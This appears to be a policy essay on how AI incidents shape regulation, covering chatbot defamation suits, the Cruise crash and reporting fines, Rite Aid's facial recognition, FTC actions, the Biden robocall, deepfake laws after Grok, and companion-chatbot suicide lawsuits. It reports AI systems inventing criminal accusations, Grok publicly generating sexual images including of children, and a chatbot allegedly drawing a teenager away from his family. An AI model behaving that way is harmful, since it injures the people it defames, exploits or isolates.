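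In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman reads the ruling as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucination cannot be acting with actual malice. Goldman also notes that Cason refused to make a company liable for every false output merely because its model hallucinates. Both points would protect developers if other courts adopted them. But the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI, because the only known reader was a journalist who checked the claim and rejected it.

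### Plaintiffs with better facts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers who believed false information in Google search results. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers explained that they had read about a case the state's attorney general had brought against the company over deceptive sales practices. There was no such case. The company sued Google in March 2025.

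Wolf River says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had told the customer that the claims were false. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial loss. No court is known to have tested that evidence. The two sides spent months arguing over which court should hear the case, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline for moving it to federal court.

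Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025 because its chatbot had placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled after four months (Haynes Boone, *Defamation in the AI Age*), so no court ruled on the claim. That October he sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools had produced between mid-August and mid-October. They included an invented criminal record and invented accusations of rape and of abusing an ex-wife who does not exist.

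Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements. It also said he had failed "to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case.

The refusal was a limited decision, because at this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true and considers only whether he could possibly succeed. Adams even let Starbuck rely on the chatbot's output, which apparently stated that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered it to be biased against him. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot whose statements he otherwise called fabricated. That objection seems right, since a chatbot that can fabricate a criminal record can just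 as easily fabricate a user count or an admission of bias. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but left it to be examined after the parties had exchanged evidence.

Starbuck's better argument is that he had warned Google. In December 2023 and February 2024, he complained publicly to the company about false statements. He says that a Google employee tried to help him, failed and resigned. Google's legal department then received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Walters, by contrast, could not show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect the falsehood. The contents of Starbuck's letters are not yet public, but if they identified specific claims, and the people responsible could have stopped those claims and did nothing, he may be able to show actual malice.

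James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is making a similar argument in federal court in Illinois. He alleges that AI Overviews displayed false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, and that false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google they were wrong. A judge let part of the case proceed that month. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not answered it by the next day, when Bot Mutiny published *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

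None of these American suits has produced a judgment against an AI company, but a German suit has. Two related publishers complained that when users searched for their names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, an AI Overview described them as known for dubious business practices. The summary had confused them with other companies. A Munich court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's pages, because the software had combined material from several sources into an answer with a structure that none of them had. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

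If the ruling survives, it could influence how Google designs its summaries, even though it came from a private suit and no German regulator had to decide that false AI summaries were a problem.

### The complaints that went to Dublin

In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had said it could not correct the date and could only block it from appearing in answers to certain prompts. The group probably chose such a harmless error to isolate the legal question. If a company must correct false personal data on request, that duty covers a wrong date of birth as well as a false claim that someone committed murder.

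Holmen's complaint followed in March 2025, this time to the authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. noyb asked it to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. In a reply quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding web search. noyb agrees ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues the false information may remain inside the system.

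That dispute shows why the accuracy rule is difficult to apply to language models. In an ordinary database, someone can find a wrong entry and correct it. But the model may never have stored the story about Holmen. It may have generated it when he asked, and could generate a different one tomorrow. Blocking his name would prevent the harm without making the model more accurate, and noyb says no one can be sure of erasing the output without retraining the whole model.

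No authority has ruled on either complaint. Both went to the Irish Data Protection Commission under the one-stop-shop rule, although noyb had asked the Austrian authority not to apply it. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the matter, and the Irish commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. That complaint was still pending in October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it. Holmen's case was also pending in late November 2026, and the last entry in noyb's log dates from June 2025.

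### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, came closest to an official inquiry into defamation by chatbot. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information, which *The Washington Post* obtained and published. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices, including ones that caused consumers "reputational harm".

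The FTC asked OpenAI about ChatGPT's capacity to "generate statements about real individuals that are false, misleading, or disparaging", as quoted in The Star's *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). It asked what complaints OpenAI had received about such statements, how the company handled those complaints and what it did to keep such statements out of ChatGPT's answers. It also asked how many users the bug behind the March 2023 data leak had affected, what information had been exposed and how the company had responded. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* shows that the demand covered many other topics, including advertising, training data and the risk that models could help people make weapons.

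It is hard to say what triggered the inquiry. Walters had sued only weeks before, but the leak was also recent, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI on 30 March and added to its complaint on 10 July (Logan, 2023, *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*). False statements were one of many topics in the inquiry, and the FTC might well have sent a similar demand without them.

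The FTC's legal basis for acting was also uncertain. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it harms consumers, they cannot avoid the harm, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Someone a chatbot defames may never have used the product, so it is debatable whether they count as a harmed consumer. In September 2023 a member of the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) wrote to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, questioning the agency's plans for "aggressively policing AI" without explicit authority from Congress.

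OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to cooperate. No fine, settlement or formal charge is publicly known to have followed. The FTC often closes investigations without acting and does not always announce the closure, so it may have closed this one. The subpoenas it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 concern safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

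### A senator's letter and a withdrawn model

The fastest response to a false accusation involved no regulator. At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, one of the company's models, had invented a rape allegation against her. Google offered Gemma to software developers, but the public could also question it in AI Studio, a website for trying out models. Within days, in early November, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio. The company said it had never intended consumers to use the model for factual questions, and kept it available to developers by other means.

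Blackburn had no power to order this, though a senator can make trouble for a company in ways that most people can't. Starbuck says he had been complaining to Google for almost two years when he sued. Google's different responses may have had more to do with who complained than with what the models had said. The concession was also easy for Google to make, since few ordinary users depended on Gemma.

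Other fixes have been similarly narrow. ChatGPT's false accusations against Holmen stopped after OpenAI added web search, which it had wider commercial reasons to do. Google's results no longer show a false summary linking a musician named MacIsaac to criminal offences, although his lawsuit over a cancelled concert continues. These fixes help the person concerned, but they also remove the most visible evidence of a general fault, which probably reduces the pressure on regulators.

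Italy's 2023 block is the only official action so far that clearly changed a product partly because of false statements about people, and it did not rest on any one person's case. Defamation is therefore a poor example of an incident that prompts regulators to act. The lack of a clear legal basis for action could explain this in the United States, but not the delay in Europe, where the accuracy rule applies and complaints have been pending for years. A false answer shown to one person is also far from what Birkland calls a focusing event, since most of these cases became news only because the victim sued or complained.

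## Products that injured people or misled buyers

No American official clearly had the power to act in the defamation cases, but California clearly did in October 2023, when a driverless car operated by Cruise injured a woman in San Francisco. Cruise needed the state's permission to put the car on the road, and the state suspended that permission 22 days after the injury.

### The San Francisco collision

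Cruise was the self-driving car unit of General Motors. To run taxis without drivers, it needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to use the roads and another from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Under the commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), Cruise could charge for rides between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on selected streets. The commission approved a larger service on 10 August 2023 in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023). That month the DMV halved Cruise's limit of 300 driverless cars in San Francisco after one of them hit a fire truck, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

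At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver struck a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

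The Nissan's driver caused the first impact, and the Cruise car could not avoid the second. Cruise's software was responsible only for the dragging, which Cruise failed to mention to its regulators.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, staff planned to play a 45-second video without explaining it. A poor internet connection probably kept the video from playing properly in three of the meetings, including those with the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Officials in those meetings did not ask about the car moving off again, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. That afternoon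 the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire departments, whose officials noticed the movement and asked about it.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after its first meeting with Cruise. The Public Utilities Commission received the full video on 19 October, two weeks after requesting footage. A Cruise employee had earlier told one of the commission's analysts by telephone that the car stopped immediately on impact, without mentioning the dragging.

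### The suspension

On 24 October the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four regulations as grounds. Under one, the DMV found that the cars were not safe for the public. Another requires it to suspend a testing permit at once if people on the road are in danger. A third applies when a manufacturer misrepresents safety information. The last covers any act or omission that makes testing an unreasonable risk, and the DMV applied it to Cruise's silence about the dragging.

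The suspension also stopped the passenger service, because the California Public Utilities Commission had made its own permit depend on the DMV's. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) notes this and adds that the commission could keep Cruise off the road even if the DMV lifted its suspension.

It is hard to tell how much the injury and Cruise's silence each contributed to the suspension. The DMV had the full video by 13 October but did not suspend the permits until 24 October. On 16 October, a DMV official hinted that the department wanted to close the matter before discussing Cruise's expansion, according to a Cruise employee's message in the Quinn Emanuel report. A week later, a political consultant relayed from the governor's office that the DMV was furious because it did not believe Cruise had shown it the full video. Both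 accounts come from Cruise's side, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Still, the accounts suggest that the DMV might have settled for questions and software changes if Cruise had been open from the start.

### Why a permit allows fast action

An authority that wants to stop an ordinary business usually has to show that the business broke a law. When the business needs a permit, much of that burden moves to the company. The DMV kept Cruise's permits suspended until it was satisfied with the company's answers to a list of questions, and it did not have to sue or prove negligence to do so. Cruise had to explain the cause of the accident, show how it had tested its changes and say why it had not shared complete data at first. These demands followed the incident closely, so the case supports both the timing and the content versions of the claim that incidents drive regulation.

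Permits also let regulators take smaller steps, such as halving a fleet. They don't guarantee safety, since the commission had expanded Cruise's service less than two months before the collision. They also don't ensure that the regulator knows what happened.

Most AI products, including chatbots and facial recognition in shops, need no permit, so regulators have none to suspend. But regulators can sometimes act quickly without one. Italy's privacy authority restricted ChatGPT ten days after the data leak, using an emergency power that applies to anyone who handles personal data. Like a permit suspension, this power let officials stop a product before they had finished investigating it. Some proposals for overseeing frontier models would create standing powers of this kind.

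### Fines for the silence

The other authorities took between eight and thirteen months, and every official penalty was for misleading them.

The California Public Utilities Commission acted first, in June 2024, fining Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had initially offered $75,000, and a commission judge asked why it should not pay more. The commission didn't need to prove intent, because under its rules a company can break the duty not to mislead just by leaving out essential facts. NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reports that Cruise's passenger permit remained suspended, with no date for its return.

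NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September. Since 2021, a standing order had required companies with automated vehicles to report certain crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of both reports, although it had sent the agency the full video on the first day. The company also agreed to report regularly for two years on matters including its mileage, software updates and traffic violations.

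In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* explains that prosecutors deferred the charge for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. The charge included an intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility for it. Ten months earlier, in a review that Cruise paid for, the law firm Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. That finding does not strictly contradict the charge, because the firm had concentrated on the meetings and the charge concerned a written report.

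The three penalties came to just over $2.1 million, none of it for the injury. Cruise settled privately with the woman for $8 million, according to SFist (2024). The suspension dealt partly with the danger from the cars. All 950 cars were also recalled a month after the collision for a software update to address that danger, according to Newsday. NHTSA investigated possible defects separately from the settlement over reporting.

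Cruise was probably easier to punish for misleading a regulator than for the woman's injuries. The reporting order specified what Cruise had to report and by when, so officials could compare its reports with the video. Blame for the injuries was harder to divide between Cruise and a driver who had fled. The fines were minor compared with the suspension, after which Cruise stopped driving nationwide, lost its chief executive and cut 24 percent of its staff.

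### Eight years of false matches at Rite Aid

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 without needing anyone's permission. Cameras compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people whom the company suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. If the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people on the list, Rite Aid instructed employees to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

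The matches were often wrong. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) described one photograph that set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. In another case, employees called the police about a Black woman because the software had matched her with a picture they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The alerts generally did not include a confidence score for the match. Rite Aid installed the system without testing its accuracy, which the first supplier had expressly declined to vouch for. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

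The FTC had to fit these facts to the FTC Act's general ban on unfair practices, which predates facial recognition. The ban covers conduct that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Rite Aid's conduct fits the test well. Employees followed and searched innocent shoppers, accused them in front of their families and made some leave without their medicines. Shoppers could not easily avoid this, because the company did not tell them about the system and ordered employees not to reveal it. Preventing theft is a real benefit, but flagging the wrong person does not prevent theft. The people harmed were also customers in the shop, so the case did not raise the doubt about whether a defamed person counts as a harmed consumer.

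On 19 December 2023, the FTC filed its complaint together with a proposed settlement. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company must delete the images it collected and, as the FTC explained, any models or algorithms derived from them, so that it cannot keep benefiting from the data. If it later uses any other automated biometric system for security, it must test the system, tell people when it adds them to a watchlist and shut the system down if it cannot control the risks. Rite Aid was already bankrupt, so the order needed approval from the bankruptcy court as well as a federal court. The order is now binding, according to the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*.

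Rite Aid told The Record that it had stopped using the system more than three years before the complaint, and before the FTC began investigating. The order therefore punished past conduct and warned other retailers, but it came too late to protect anyone while the system was running.

Years of ordinary harm gave the FTC a strong case against Rite Aid, but they do not explain why it acted in 2023, and no single event clearly triggered it. When it announced the case, the FTC called misuse of biometric data a "high priority" and pointed to a warning it had issued earlier that year. It also had an unusual advantage because Rite Aid had been under an FTC data security order since 2010, and the agency accused the company of breaking that order too.

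### The 2024 sweep

The FTC even more clearly chose its own timing on 25 September 2024, when it announced actions against five companies under the name Operation AI Comply. PYMNTS's *FTC Enforcement Sweep Targets ‘Fever Pitch’ of AI Scams* quotes FTC chair Lina Khan as saying that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The law firm Mintz (2024) saw the sweep as a sign that the agency was determined to apply its existing powers to AI.

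Three of the targets, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, had promised customers easy income from online businesses. According to Reed Smith, FTC staff called these cases "oldies but not-so-goodies" because the agency had pursued such schemes long before anyone advertised them with AI. An August 2025 update to Werner's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (2024) records that the operators of the first two accepted or received permanent bans on marketing business opportunities.

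The fourth company, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024), it promised the expertise of a human lawyer, and the FTC alleged that it had failed to test whether its chatbot met that standard. Because this was a deception case, the FTC needed to show only that the company had misled buyers about what they were paying for, not that a customer had lost in court because of bad advice.

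Some customers of these businesses had probably complained, and complaints often bring a company to the FTC's attention. But no accident or scandal connected the five cases, and the agency announced them together to make a point about AI. The harms were ordinary and policy determined the timing, which doesn't fit well with the view that each action follows a particular incident.

### The Rytr reversal

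Rytr, the fifth company, sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for producing testimonials and reviews. Arnold & Porter (2024) contrasts this case with the other four, which its lawyers considered routine. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive other people with fake reviews, but did not accuse it of deceiving the customers themselves. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering such services.

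Of all these cases, Rytr's came closest to a capability argument, because the FTC objected to what customers could do with the tool. It is also the one the agency undid, setting the order aside on 22 December 2025 with Rytr's consent. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, made the decision.

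The commissioners gave a political reason and a legal one for setting aside the order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy, the commissioners concluded that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation of the FTC Act. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

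Lawyers took the FTC's decision to set aside its Rytr order as guidance for future cases. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the FTC will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) expects the agency to avoid cases that rest mainly on speculation about what users might do. The FTC said in a press release, quoted by Wiggin and Dana, that it will still target companies that lie about their own AI. It can also demand information without alleging a violation, as it did in its inquiry into companion chatbots.

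The FTC has therefore moved closer to acting only after someone has been hurt or misled. The statute also covers practices that are "likely" to cause substantial injury, so different commissioners could return to the broader reading. For now, a developer whose model could help people do serious harm is less likely to face an unfairness claim than it was in 2024, as long as nobody has used the model that way and the company has been honest about it.

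## Voice cloning, sexual deepfakes and harm to children

In the cases so far, authorities mainly enforced existing laws. Some ordinary incidents have also led to new rules, particularly when AI copied someone's voice or body or a child became attached to a chatbot. The fastest of these rules took 18 days and one of the slowest took 19 months. The difference seems to depend mostly on how much work officials and legislators had finished before the incident.

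### The robocall ruling

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. According to the League of Women Voters, which took part in a lawsuit over the call, it urged them to "save" their vote for the general election and falsely warned that they would lose it by voting in the primary. The caller ID showed the number of a prominent local Democrat. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the call and said he had meant it as a warning about AI.

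Eighteen days later, on 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, voted unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC (2024) overstated the effect of its decision when it announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. As *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains, such calls are still legal under the same restrictions as other artificial-voice calls, which generally require the recipient's consent.

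Before the New Hampshire robocalls, the FCC had already begun to examine whether the 1991 act covered AI voices. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the agency's inquiry into AI and illegal robocalls to 15 November 2023. Comments came from 26 state attorneys general. An analysis on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, describes the ruling as confirming what the FCC had suggested in November.

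There is no public sign that the FCC had set a date for a decision, though. Its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed the ruling on 31 January, ten days after the call. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) describes the proposal as an apparent response to both the call and the attorneys general. The call probably turned an open inquiry into a quick vote, which supports the timing version of the claim. The call had much less influence on the ruling's content. The fake Biden message was a recording, so the word "prerecorded" in the 1991 act probably covered it already. The ruling matters more for software that generates a voice during a live call.

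The penalties didn't depend on the ruling either. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, and in September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under an older law against falsifying caller ID. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. He has said he will not pay the FCC fine.

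The voters' own lawsuit was more successful. According to the League of Women Voters, three companies involved in the calls settled, and a court order against Kramer then closed the case. The calls led to a new reading of an old law within three weeks, while the attempt to convict Kramer took seventeen months and failed.

### The Take It Down Act

A sexual deepfake is an image or video made or altered with AI to show a real person naked or in a sexual act. People once needed some skill to make one, but by 2023 cheap "nudification" apps could produce one from an ordinary photograph.

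That October, boys at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of girls in their school, and a student in Aledo, Texas, did the same to several classmates. Two of the victims, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, both 14, began campaigning with their mothers for new laws. Berry's family said that her images stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz of Texas contacted the company.

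In late January 2024, the same week as the New Hampshire robocall, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post reached about 47 million views before X removed it. Within a week senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

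Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, introduced a different bill, the Take It Down Act, in June 2024. The House did not pass it that year, and they reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, nineteen months after the school cases.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. It also requires websites and apps that host users' content to let people report such images. Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* explains that after a valid request the platform must remove the image, and any identical copies, within 48 hours. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so this duty began on 19 May 2026. The FTC enforces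 the duty and has sent warning letters to companies. It can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

Parts of the act long predated the incidents. Members of Congress had been proposing to criminalise the sharing of real intimate images since 2016, and Representative Joseph Morelle had introduced a bill on AI-generated ones in May 2023, five months before the two school cases. The removal duty is easier to trace to a particular victim. Berry complained that nobody would take the images down, and the act sets a deadline for removing them. The deepfakes seem to have won support for an old proposal and led Congress to add the removal duty to it.

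Digital rights groups opposed the 48-hour removal duty because it may lead platforms to delete lawful material. Platforms risk a fine for ignoring a valid request but very little for removing a legitimate image, and small companies have little time to check. Trump gave critics an example when he told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. These objections were well known before the House vote but persuaded almost no one.

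### Grok and the laws that were waiting

In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. When users replied to a stranger's picture with a short instruction, Grok posted the altered version publicly underneath. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number from a sample, so it is imprecise.

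Few AI incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event as well as the Grok incident. The harm was sudden and fell on identifiable people, and officials saw the images at the same time as the public because Grok published them itself.

Countries in South-East Asia acted first. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon followed. None of them needed a new law. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X committed in writing to "concrete steps", according to an official quoted in RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The official said access was conditional, and The News International's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* adds that the ministry threatened another suspension if it found violations. Malaysia lifted its block after similar promises. Indonesia's block lasted about three weeks,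 slightly less than Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023, and ended in much the same way.

Britain had an unusually complete set of legal tools. Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 had also made it a crime to create or request such images of adults, but ministers had not yet brought that offence into force. In the UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall promised to do so "in the coming weeks". Within days, the government had changed this to "this week", in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). In her letter *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, Davies-Jones (2026), a justice minister, confirms that she signed the necessary regulations on 15 January. The offence took effect on 6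 February, about six weeks after the scandal began.

In this case, the incident affected almost nothing except the timing. The offence had been on the statute book for half a year and needed only a minister's signature to take effect.

The government also had the Crime and Policing Bill in Parliament, introduced in February 2025. It had announced a ban on nudification tools in December, shortly before the scandal, and now promised to put the ban in this bill. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) lists the Act's main additions, including offences of making or supplying tools that generate intimate images, and a 48-hour removal duty like the American one.

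The case also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, but it could investigate only the social network, not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. Ofcom (2026) explained that the act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and cannot generate pornography. Even where a chatbot is covered, the act generally does not apply to images it creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other. The Crime and Policing Act gives ministers the power to extend the online safety rules to AI services.

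Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, also pointed out that the ban on nudification tools might not cover Grok, although the government had promoted the ban in response to Grok. Kendall had told her that it would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to make such images, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026). Grok has many other uses. The final offence seems broader, since Osborne Clarke describes it as covering a program or service used to create intimate images, but how far it reaches general chatbots is still uncertain.

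The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

The EU also had a bill under way, the AI omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The proposal did not originally cover nudification, but Parliament's lead negotiator, the Irish member Michael McNamara, pushed for a ban (Irish Legal News, *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*). Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or use AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate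 child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

This is better evidence than the British offence for the content version of the claim. EU legislators used a bill intended to lighten the AI Act to add a new prohibition, and they probably would not have done so in early 2026 without Grok. The whole process took about eleven months, which is fast for EU legislation.

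### What has happened to Grok since

X said in mid-January that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of real people. But in June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing.

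Neither of the main investigations has produced a penalty. In October 2026, Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It also narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints handling, after X changed its systems to keep pornography from users who had not proved their age. The Commission's case was still open on 3 December. Britain's data protection authority opened its own investigation into X and xAI in February.

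Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when it had yet to enforce its existing rules. Her doubt is reasonable for X, which the Digital Services Act clearly covers, but weaker for the small apps and websites that account for most sexual deepfakes. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women was depicted in, or associated with, deepfake pornography. They argue that most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, where the EU's strongest duties do not apply, and note that EU law still has no fixed deadline for removal.

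The ban applies to small providers, but someone has to enforce it against them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still accessible a day after the ban took effect. One day is too soon to judge the law, but the finding shows that few of these sites closed voluntarily in the months when they knew the ban was coming.

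### Children and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. Italy blocked one, Replika, in 2023, partly to protect children. American legislators took up the subject after families alleged that chatbots had contributed to their children's deaths.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. She alleged that they had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship, that one had posed as a therapist, and that the company had no adequate safeguards for a child who expressed suicidal thoughts. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle, so no court has decided whether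 her allegations were true.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

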